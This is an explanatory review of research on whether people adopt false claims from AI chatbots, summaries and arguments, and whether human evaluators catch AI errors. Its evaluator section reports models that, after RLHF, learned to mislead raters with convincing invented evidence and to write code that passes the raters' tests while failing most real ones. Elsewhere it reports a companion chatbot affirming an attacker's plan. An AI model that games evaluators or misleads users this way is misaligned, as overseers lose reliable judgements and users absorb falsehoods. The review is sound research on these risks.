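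The largest set of experiments compares different ways of presenting AI arguments, but has no human persuaders. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to talk with language models about politics. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Some people read a 200-word AI message instead.

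Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points (41%) more than its written message did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the short messages alone moved people by about seven points, about two-thirds as much as the conversations, which moved them by a little over ten.

As in the 2025 comparison of summary and chat, extra time may explain part of the difference: the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most people can read 200 words in about one. To test whether the exchange itself matters, researchers could show one person the complete text of somebody else's conversation and see whether it persuades her as much as it did the original participant. (An exchange can also include confirming feedback, which increased false memories in interviews long before chatbots.)

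A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The longest delay in the experiments on AI and false memory was a week. This result shows that conversations with AI can have lasting effects, but not that people remembered anything false.

Political opinions are usually neither true nor false, and the ratings, like those in the conspiracy experiments, didn't cover the chatbots' individual claims. Suppose a chatbot argues for rent control and invents a figure for how much rents have risen. One reader may come to support rent control because of the other arguments, without believing the figure. Another may remain just as opposed but believe the figure and repeat it to a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues would have recorded a change only in the first reader, even though it was the second who adopted a false statement.

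### Does it matter who readers think wrote it?

Experiments on labels can be much cleaner than comparisons of AI and human writing, because researchers can change who readers think wrote a text without changing the text itself. In the second history experiment, Karell and colleagues told half of the participants whether an AI or a human had written the summaries and told the rest nothing. Those told they were reading AI text scored slightly higher than those who read the same summaries without a label, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the accident experiment, telling people that the summary came from an AI also had no detectable effect on how well they resisted the wrong road sign.

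Karell and colleagues also cite experiments in which labels did affect belief. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people are sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines are true or a human wrote them. They say this is because readers assume the AI did all the work. But Gallegos and co-workers (2025) found that AI labels do not make messages less persuasive.

Outside the news, AI labels often lower people's opinion of a text. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, summarise findings from several fields that people trusted content less, or thought less of it, when they believed an AI had produced it or helped with it.

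These findings may conflict less than they seem to. People rating a headline can see the label and mark the headline down because of it, while people taking a memory test rely on what they remember, which may not include the label.

An experiment by Metzger and colleagues suggests that people often don't absorb AI text more readily than human text. The researchers asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites. Three were sites that people associate with AI text, such as ChatGPT, and three had human authors, such as Wikipedia. In a surprise test afterwards, participants had to pick out the old statements from new ones and name the website where each had appeared.

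People who forget which site a statement came from may still remember that it was an AI, and so wrongly attribute a ChatGPT statement to Gemini rather than Wikipedia. Metzger and colleagues used a statistical model to separate such partial memories from guesses. They estimated that people recognised 79% of the statements but remembered the exact website for only 1% of those from AI sites and 5% of those from human-written sites. When people had forgotten which human-written site a statement came from, they still remembered 12% of the time that humans had written it. The equivalent estimate for AI sites was zero, though a true value of about 10% would also fit the data.

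Readers in this experiment remembered the claims but forgot their source, a source-monitoring failure that makes it possible for people to adopt false claims. But they were bad at remembering sources of any kind, and their instructions did not draw attention to the difference between AI and human authors. A prominent label might be easier to remember. Even a label that readers soon forget could help if it makes them check a claim when they first see it.

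#### A low opinion of the source

A reader's opinion of a source may have little effect on her memory. *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory* (Shao, 2026) reports three studies in which participants learned a short story and then answered an interviewer's questions about it. The questions stated false information outright, only implied it, or contained none. Participants also rated the interviewer's competence, sociability and morality.

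Both kinds of false information led to more errors of the corresponding kind. Participants gave lower ratings to interviewers who stated false information outright. If this wariness had protected them, those with a lower opinion of the interviewer should have remembered more accurately, but Shao found no association between the two. The robbery and accident experiments also found no link between trust in AI and resistance to false details.

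Shao's interviewers were not AIs, and people formed their own opinions of them, so the studies are weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. They still suggest caution about using trust ratings to measure risk, because someone who says she doesn't trust chatbots may still repeat what one told her.

### What might give AI text an advantage?

Researchers usually offer four reasons why AI text might be especially convincing: readers see AI as an authority, the text is fluent, it sounds confident, or it contains many claims. Only the first has come close to being tested directly, in the experiments with labels.

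Those experiments give little support to the idea that people absorb AI text *because* they regard AI as an authority. When an AI label affected belief, it usually lowered it. But if some readers trust a text more when they learn that an AI wrote it and others trust it less, the label may appear to have no effect on average. This is a real possibility, since people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in the conspiracy experiments. An AI that speaks for a hospital or a police force might also carry much more authority than a label alone.

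#### Fluency

Karell and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's summaries worked better because they were easier to read. Their sentences were generally shorter than Wikipedia's, and they scored better on two standard readability formulas. This fits the older finding that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process. But the researchers note that they measured readability in only a handful of texts and didn't vary it. ChatGPT's summaries may also have been better organised, or have left out distracting details.

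In the quiz, the more persuasive text was harder to read. By one common formula, based on the length of words and sentences, Claude's messages required about eight years of American schooling and the human persuaders' messages between three and four. Ease of reading in this narrow sense can't explain both results. Fluency could still have played a part, because a long message in polished English may be easier to follow than a terse one with typing errors.

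A direct test would be fairly simple, but none of the comparisons of AI and human text ran one. Researchers could have a model write the same claims, some of them false, in both plain and awkward prose, check that the content is identical, and see which version's false claims people adopt more often.

#### Confident tone

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude may have succeeded partly because it used extreme words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely". Claude used these more often than people did, and quiz-takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. The researchers analysed five features of the text, and only the use of extreme words reliably accounted for some of Claude's advantage.

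However, they accounted for only about 1.4 of its 7.9 points. In the same analysis, the number of words accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but that estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −1.4 to 10.9), so length might explain none of the advantage or all of it. Claude's messages were so much longer than the human ones that the analysis had little chance of separating the effect of length from the effects of their other features. The results therefore don't show that tone mattered and length didn't.

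There are other reasons to doubt that confident wording explains Claude's persuasiveness. Claude also hedged less than people did, using fewer words such as "maybe", but hedging had no detectable connection with whether quiz-takers followed the advice. DeepSeek used extreme words more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. Liu and colleagues also didn't assign the wording at random. A model may write "definitely" when it has a good argument, and the argument could be what persuades people. Having the same model make the same argument in either a confident or a tentative tone would settle the matter, but the study didn't include this test.

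#### Density of claims

The density of claims has the strongest evidence after labels, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions that affect it. They told models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The most successful strategy, concentrating on facts and evidence, changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

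The researchers randomised the instruction but not the number of claims. A model that concentrates on evidence may write longer replies and sound more like an expert, which could also persuade people. A stricter experiment would keep the length and tone the same and vary only the number of claims.

The instruction to use facts also made the models less accurate. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% with other strategies to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

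The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1, to use invented information, but this didn't make it more persuasive. That test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

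The number of false claims people meet can affect how many they adopt, even if false claims add nothing to persuasion. In the average conversation, the models made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one false claim per conversation. In the combination of conditions that the researchers predicted would persuade people most, the models made 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims per conversation. A person could be as sceptical of each claim as she would be with a human author and still leave such a conversation with more false beliefs, because she has met about seven times as many false claims as in the average conversation.

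## Do experiments with planted errors say anything about ordinary use?

In the accident experiment, people clicked through a summary one sentence at a time, and one sentence contained a mistake chosen by the researchers. They could not watch the video again before they answered. Someone who asks a chatbot about last week's election, by contrast, may get an answer with no errors. If there is an error, she may skip that part, and if she reads it, she can open the sources or look elsewhere.

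Experimenters also pick errors that people are likely to miss, because they learn little from an error that everyone spots. Planted errors may be harder to resist than the average real error. But the participants had seen the accident or had read a correct version first. People usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they have no memory that contradicts a wrong one.

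For a person to end up with a false belief in ordinary use, four things have to happen:

1. The output contains a false claim.
2. She reads that claim.
3. She doesn't discover the error by checking.
4. She adopts the claim.

Multiplying the four rates gives the share of answers that leave someone with a false belief, but only if each rate is based on the cases that remain after the previous step. People presumably check odd-looking claims more often than plausible ones, so the errors that reach the fourth step are the more believable ones.

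### How often are the answers wrong?

One of the largest audits of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

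The 45% also includes answers with poor sourcing, opinion presented as fact, opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster, or missing context, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. A true answer could still count because it cited no source, or cited one that didn't support it. Significant accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of the answers, according to a press release by the EBU (2025).

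The prompts may have made sourcing look worse than it would in ordinary use. They included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few members of the public would make. Gemini also raised the average a great deal, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with about a third for the other three assistants. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

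Broadcasters have a stake in these results, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences and use the report to call for more control over their own content. The 45% would also be easier to interpret if the same journalists had rated human-written answers. But the report also records an improvement in the BBC's own tests, where the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second.

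Newer audits suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish readership research organisation repeated the exercise and got similar results. For the more recent *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They report that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, but that some presented old information as current.

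TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* gives examples from the audit, which began in mid-July 2026 and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as the current prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, but had not subtracted the arrivals on 1 August itself.

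Most people in Britain would notice if an answer named the wrong prime minister, but hardly anyone would notice if its number of arrivals included one day too many. The second error is a lot like a planted one, because it is small and plausible and the rest of the answer is sensible. Some real errors therefore resemble planted ones, though nobody knows what share are this hard to spot.

In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims that its reporters were about to debunk, and found 39 major errors in five months. We can't work out an error rate for ordinary use from this, because the total number of answers isn't given and the questions were about material that was already misleading people.

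A false-claim rate of 5% to 20% seems a reasonable working assumption for ordinary news questions. The rate can be far higher for harder tasks, as the audit of 20 video summaries showed.

### Does anyone open the sources?

AI summaries often come with links, and readers could catch many errors by following them, but they rarely do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, they made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of cases when the page had an AI summary, and in 15% when it didn't.

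People clicked links inside the summary even less often, in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to Pew's wording as quoted in the blog post *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. The Decoder's headline gives this as 1% of users, which is a different claim, because someone who follows one link in fifty summaries is still a user who clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same 8% and 15%, probably from the same data, and counts only clicks on the first three links in a summary, so the true rate may be slightly above 1%.

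The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking. Google shows summaries for only some searches, and a search for somebody's age may need no click with or without one.

Chatbot users seem to check a little more often. In a user study described in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using ChatGPT clicked references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time, the highest rates of any system tested. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate. The figures are higher when people report what they would do. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a UK survey for a publishers' association in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google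 search with an AI summary.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. People may click a link just to read more, or check an answer without using its links. In a pilot for the experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, participants ignored a search button provided for checking the chatbot's answers and went to Google instead. Counting uses of the button would have missed nearly all of this checking. For the experiment itself, the researchers built a browser extension that recorded which tabs people had open.

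Checking also helps only if the source exposes the mistake. One Gemini model gave Full Fact the false answer that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and the links it supplied as evidence led to fake news articles. In another audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots instructed to cite their sources did so in roughly 86% to 94% of answers, depending on the region, but a chatbot's citation rate was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

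### A thousand answers

The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers at each of the four steps. The last column shows how the final result changes if one rate varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

| Step | Assumed rate | Cases left | Range for the rate | Adopted errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contains a false claim | 10% | 100 | 5–20% | 4.5–18 |
| Person reads the claim | 50% | 50 | 25–100% | 4.5–18 |
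| She doesn't discover the error by checking | 90% | 45 | 75–99% | 7.5–10 |
| She adopts the claim | 20% | 9 | 5–80% | 2–36 |

The 10% is half of the broadcasters' figure for significant accuracy problems, to allow for better models since 2025. The 50% is a guess. The 90% is roughly based on the click rates. The 20% is the low end of the estimated drop in accuracy after the misleading summary in the accident experiment.

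With these assumptions, nine answers in 1,000 leave someone with a false belief. A person who asks ten questions a day would adopt about 33 errors a year. That number is too uncertain to quote as a finding, because varying the adoption rate alone across its range would change it to anywhere from 8 to 131.

How often readers check is uncertain, but this uncertainty hardly affects the result. Even if 12% of readers catch an error rather than 1%, 88% still miss it. Checking would have to become much more common and more successful to make a large difference.

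Adoption is the least understood factor. The rate could be as low as 5% if people forget most of what they read within days, or if real errors are easier to spot than planted ones. It could be near 80%, at least in the short run, for people who have no view of their own. GPT-4.5 got students to switch to a false answer 82% of the time on questions they were unsure about, although many would have switched anyway. No known study has tracked whether people believe unplanned errors from their own AI conversations weeks later. How often people read the false part is also unmeasured, but the plausible range is narrower because someone who asks a question will usually read at least the sentence that answers it.

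The calculation leaves out what people would have believed without AI. Search results and newspapers also contain errors, so a person who adopts nine errors from a chatbot may have avoided six from other sources. The calculation also leaves out the true things people learn from chatbots.

### Summaries on search and shopping pages

Some experiments come closer to ordinary use by placing AI summaries where people normally see them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary.

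Attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the summary's position. Summaries about harms also reduced people's intentions to act and their support for related policies, while summaries about benefits had no reliable effect on either. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but when the two kinds of summary were considered separately, this difference was reliable only for summaries about harms.

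These results show that a summary can affect people who can also see other search results. They don't show that people take over false statements, because every sentence in a summary that lists only harms can be true.

People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed in several of the comparisons, as in the conspiracy experiments.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied AI summaries of Amazon customer reviews. Its 278 participants rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, after seeing the product description, again after seeing either an AI summary or a set of reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers had rewritten real summaries so that each product had a positive and a negative summary. For example, the camera's autofocus was described as fast in one and slow in the other.

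The summaries moved ratings by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. They had much more influence when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. When the two disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. So readers can correct for a misleading summary if they also see contrary evidence. On a real page the summary usually comes first, and many people may never read the reviews.

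Wang and colleagues also compared what influenced people with what they said had helped them. The AI summary was the stronger influence in 27% to 28% of cases, but people ranked it above the reviews in only 15.6%. Wang and colleagues describe the first figure as about twice the second. This ratio is rough, because other figures in the paper are consistent with the summary being the stronger influence in up to 39% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted ties.

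The interpretation is also open to question because the analysis was exploratory and participants ranked how helpful each source was, which isn't the same as how much it influenced them. Someone who knows little about a camera may change her rating a lot after a short summary, then read four detailed reviews that confirm the summary and leave her rating unchanged. She could reasonably call the reviews more helpful. Participants also had some awareness of the influence, since their rankings matched the stronger source in about two-thirds of cases. Still, the result is a reason not to measure influence by asking people whether AI influenced them.

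### When the chatbot is right

An accurate chatbot can remove false beliefs. The best-known evidence concerns long-held conspiracy theories, where a model can draw on decades of debunking. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, theories that were only days old.

Researchers ran one experiment with 472 people after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds, others read a list of known facts, and others talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject.

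Participants' belief in their own theories ended up lower than with the unrelated conversation, by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second. The list of facts lowered belief by only about one point. The chatbot may have done better because it could respond to the particular reason someone gave for their suspicions, although a conversation also demands more attention than a list.

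Researchers disagree more about why such conversations work than about whether they do. *Just the Facts* (2026) attributes the effect mainly to relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence. That fits most of the results, but when the first experiment took place, almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump. The chatbot relied less on facts than it does with older theories, and more on urging caution while so much was unknown. It was still about as effective as in the Kirk experiment, where it had more facts to use. Evidence may therefore help the most without being essential, or it may be enough to point out that there is no evidence for a plot.

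It is uncertain how far the benefit carries over to later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden. That study wasn't preregistered. In the preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan (a difference of 0.5 points, P = 0.75). Belief in conspiracy theories in general was 3.3 points lower a month later, a barely significant difference (P = 0.044).

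These effects are real and should be included in any estimate of how chatbots affect people's beliefs. But they depend on the chatbot's instructions, since a chatbot instructed to do so can also persuade people to believe a conspiracy theory.

Evidence that chatbots raise knowledge varies more in quality. The history experiments by Karell and colleagues tested what people had learned from ChatGPT's summaries, and readers did well. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting-advice chatbot tended to agree that they understood the political landscape better, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale. But they rated their own learning, and people who had just learned something false would also feel that they had learned.

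#### Better answers, but no better judgement

If people learned from accurate chatbots how to recognise falsehoods, they would also be better at spotting errors elsewhere, including a chatbot's own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested for such learning over a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new ones alone. The researchers had already removed the items that the system got wrong, so the chatbot nearly always argued for the truth.

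Accuracy on the items people discussed rose by about 21 percentage points. Participants who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with a right answer almost never did. But participants' accuracy on new items, measured straight after the conversations, was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from mistaking fake items for real ones.

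Rani and colleagues suggest that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term, but their data support a weaker conclusion. At the start of each session, before any help, people were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, which could be due to chance (95% interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7). The drop after the conversations was sharper, but tiredness or a loss of interest could explain it. Since everyone used the chatbot, there was also no comparison group to show whether people would have got worse anyway. Still, people showed no sign of improving after three sessions with a chatbot that explained its reasoning.

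So an accurate chatbot can correct the claim under discussion without making its user better at spotting the next false one. Better models reduce the rate at the first of the four steps, but there is no evidence yet that using them reduces the rate at the last.

### False beliefs that users bring with them

All four steps assume that the false claim starts with the AI, but sometimes it starts with the user. Before Jaswant Singh Chail broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, he spent weeks discussing his plans with an AI companion called Sarai. When he described himself as a sniper, Sarai told him he was well trained.

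Deccan Herald opens with this case in an article about a 2026 paper by Osler of the University of Exeter. Osler argues that people who rely on a chatbot to think, remember and tell their own story can come to "hallucinate" *with* it. Osler draws on distributed cognition, the view that thinking can take place across people and their tools. A notebook can hold a false belief for its owner, but a chatbot also agrees, elaborates and expresses sympathy. Osler adds that chatbots have the authority of a technology that seems to know a great deal.

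This is a philosophical argument, though the newspaper reports it as something a study "found". As the article describes it, the argument rests on a theory of the mind and on cases of chatbots reinforcing distorted beliefs. Such cases show that this can happen, but not how often it does or whether a person would have held the belief just as firmly without the chatbot. Chail, for example, had his plan before the chatbot Sarai approved of it.

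The argument is right that experiments with planted errors miss the errors people supply themselves. A person can't adopt such an error from a chatbot, but the chatbot may change how sure she is of it. The nearest experimental evidence is the 2001 study by Zaragoza and her co-workers, in which confirming feedback strengthened witnesses' false memories of details they had made up. Those witnesses were answering a human interviewer in an experiment, and it is still unknown whether weeks of agreement from an AI companion have a similar effect on someone's beliefs about her own life.

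## Do people who review AI text take over its errors?

Few ordinary readers open the sources behind an AI answer, but evaluators have the job of judging whether a model's output is correct or good. An evaluator might be a crowdworker who rates a chatbot's answers for the company that trains it, or a police officer who has to approve an AI draft of her own report.

Evaluators should resist errors better than ordinary readers because they know to look for them. Checking every sentence helped readers of error-filled stories resist the errors. Evaluators may also have the source, such as the article that a summary is based on. But they often work under time pressure and judge many outputs in a row. If a model makes the same mistake in many answers, an evaluator reads it repeatedly, and repetition can make it seem true.

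### Missing an error and adopting it

Suppose an evaluator marks an answer about Sydney as correct, although it gives 1942 instead of 1932 as the year the Harbour Bridge opened. This is a false approval, which means judging a wrong output to be correct. She may have skipped the sentence with the date, or had doubts and guessed. She has adopted the error only if she would later give 1942 as the date herself.

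An evaluator may also reject an answer because it gets a city's population wrong, yet still believe the false date it gives. The rate of false approvals therefore doesn't measure how often evaluators adopt false statements, or even set an upper limit on it. Most research on evaluators counts approvals because developers use them.

### Evaluators before and after a model's training

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of outputs, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. If people approve answers that merely look right, the chatbot can raise its score by making answers look right.

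Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They had people judge a model's outputs from before and after such training, without saying which was which. There were two tasks, with 250 questions each:

- In the first task, the model answered a question about a long text by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had the text in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
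- In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

Wen and colleagues already knew which outputs were right. For the texts, several people had worked out the answers without a time limit, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. The table shows the results for three kinds of training.

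| Task and what the training rewarded | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts: predicted judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Long texts: predicted preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

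Training barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators approved its outputs more often. The share of wrong outputs they approved rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

If correctness had not changed, the first two columns of figures would also show which mistakes the evaluators made. In the first row, they would have approved about 11 more wrong answers and about five fewer correct ones per 100 outputs. For the programs, they would have approved about 14 more wrong ones and the same number of correct ones. So most of the extra mistakes were false approvals, although the first kind of training also seems to have made people doubt some correct answers.

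Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few unusually gullible people can't explain the result. The result for programs is only just significant, though (P = 0.049). The evaluators also put in at least as much effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the texts, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

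#### Three minutes with a long text

These evaluators had the source but hardly any time to use it. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or some 3,700 words. Reading that much takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so an evaluator could read perhaps a fifth of a text before having to answer. Even before the training, evaluators judged more than 40% of the answers wrongly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. After the first kind of training, they judged more than half wrongly.

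People who can't read the whole text have to judge an answer by the model's argument, and these arguments became more persuasive after training. Before training, they sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, their invented evidence was more convincing, and their logical mistakes were subtler. The trained model also picked out passages from the text that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

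Some of the rise in false approvals may therefore come from models contradicting themselves less, an improvement that developers would normally welcome. Without those contradictions, evaluators lose the clue that mostly helped people in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, whether or not training has taught the model anything specific about misleading people. However, Wen and colleagues found that a model trained directly on correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, is the main cause.

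The programs misled people in a different way, by passing the tests that evaluators wrote. In a pilot, evaluators had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test that an evaluator tried, while wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but it was the only one of the two that passed all of the evaluator's tests. It was also harder to read, with complicated nested loops and no separate functions.

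Wen and colleagues had more or less built this outcome into the training. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This substitute agreed with evaluators' judgements (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as evaluators agreed with one another (0.63). But the programming result comes from training on an imitation of hurried checking, which isn't quite the same as training on human feedback.

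#### An early result, and one about approvals

Both models had only seven billion parameters, and one was based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many errors get past evaluators today. The mistakes that remain could be easier or harder to spot. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the time limits or compare more and less skilled evaluators, and either could greatly affect how many errors evaluators miss.

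The experiment also can't show what the evaluators believed. They rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. For programs, a judgement made with full confidence earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. A judgement made with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. Someone with no idea would make $5 on average by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming to be fairly confident and $2 by answering "unsure", so some of the false approvals must have been guesses made for the higher expected payment. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

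### Confident answers and long ones

Evaluators also judge the same kind of content differently depending on its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write either cautiously, as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions then marked errors in the outputs. The researchers carefully checked some of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

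The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more of them in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They even got one comparison backwards. They found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.)

This is better evidence about tone than the quiz in which Claude's use of words like "definitely" was correlated with its success, because here the researchers controlled the instruction. But besides changing the tone, the instruction made cautious models refuse to answer much more often. The main comparison leaves out refusals, but the remaining answers still differed in content. The researchers also concede that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased.

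Another part of the study suggests how tone might have this effect. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The crowdworkers apparently let their overall impression of an answer guide their judgement of its facts. If so, an authoritative tone could hide errors by making a good impression.

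Factual errors affected overall quality scores even less, and much less than refusals to answer, which lowered the scores the most. Assertiveness and quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), although this may partly be because good answers sound more assertive.

Length may have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues say that people approve flawed answers when the answers are wordy, citing a 2023 study by Kabir and co-workers that compared ChatGPT's answers to software questions with those on Stack Overflow. Preferring longer answers isn't always a mistake, since they can contain more useful information, but it becomes a problem when the extra words make an answer look more reliable than it is.

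More generally, people do not seem able to judge from a model's explanation how far to trust its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read models' answers with their standard explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. These estimates matched the models' accuracy much less well than the models' internal confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. A model's explanation can thus leave readers confident in an answer even when the model's internal confidence is low.

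### With the video one click away

Wen's evaluators were told to judge carefully but had little time. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 people who had plenty of time and the source at hand, but no instructions to look for errors.

Participants answered three questions in each of three rounds, on the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The answers were in YouTube videos, which participants could watch or ignore. Some participants had videos of less than a minute, and others had videos of up to about four minutes. A third of the participants had only the videos. Another third also had an AI assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had access to the videos and gave accurate answers. For the rest, the assistant was accurate in the first two rounds, but in the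 third it followed an instruction to give plausible wrong answers, and did so more than 90% of the time.

The table shows how often people with the longer videos answered correctly, depending on whether they had watched more than half of the segment that contained the answer.

| Help available | Watched the segment | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Videos and accurate assistant | 93% | 85% |
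| Videos and misleading assistant | 81% | about 20% |

Among people who had watched the segment, the misleading assistant lowered scores by 9.4 points with short videos and only 5.1 points with long ones. People who hadn't watched it got about 20% right with videos of either length. They gave 45% of all answers with short videos and 60% with long ones.

These figures probably overstate how well watching the video protects people. About a quarter of all answers from people with an assistant came from those who had watched the segment and never consulted the assistant, and at most another 22% came from those who did both. So roughly half of the answers in the "watched" column may have come from people who never saw a false answer. If these people lost nothing, those who both watched the video and consulted the misleading assistant lost roughly 10 to 20 points.

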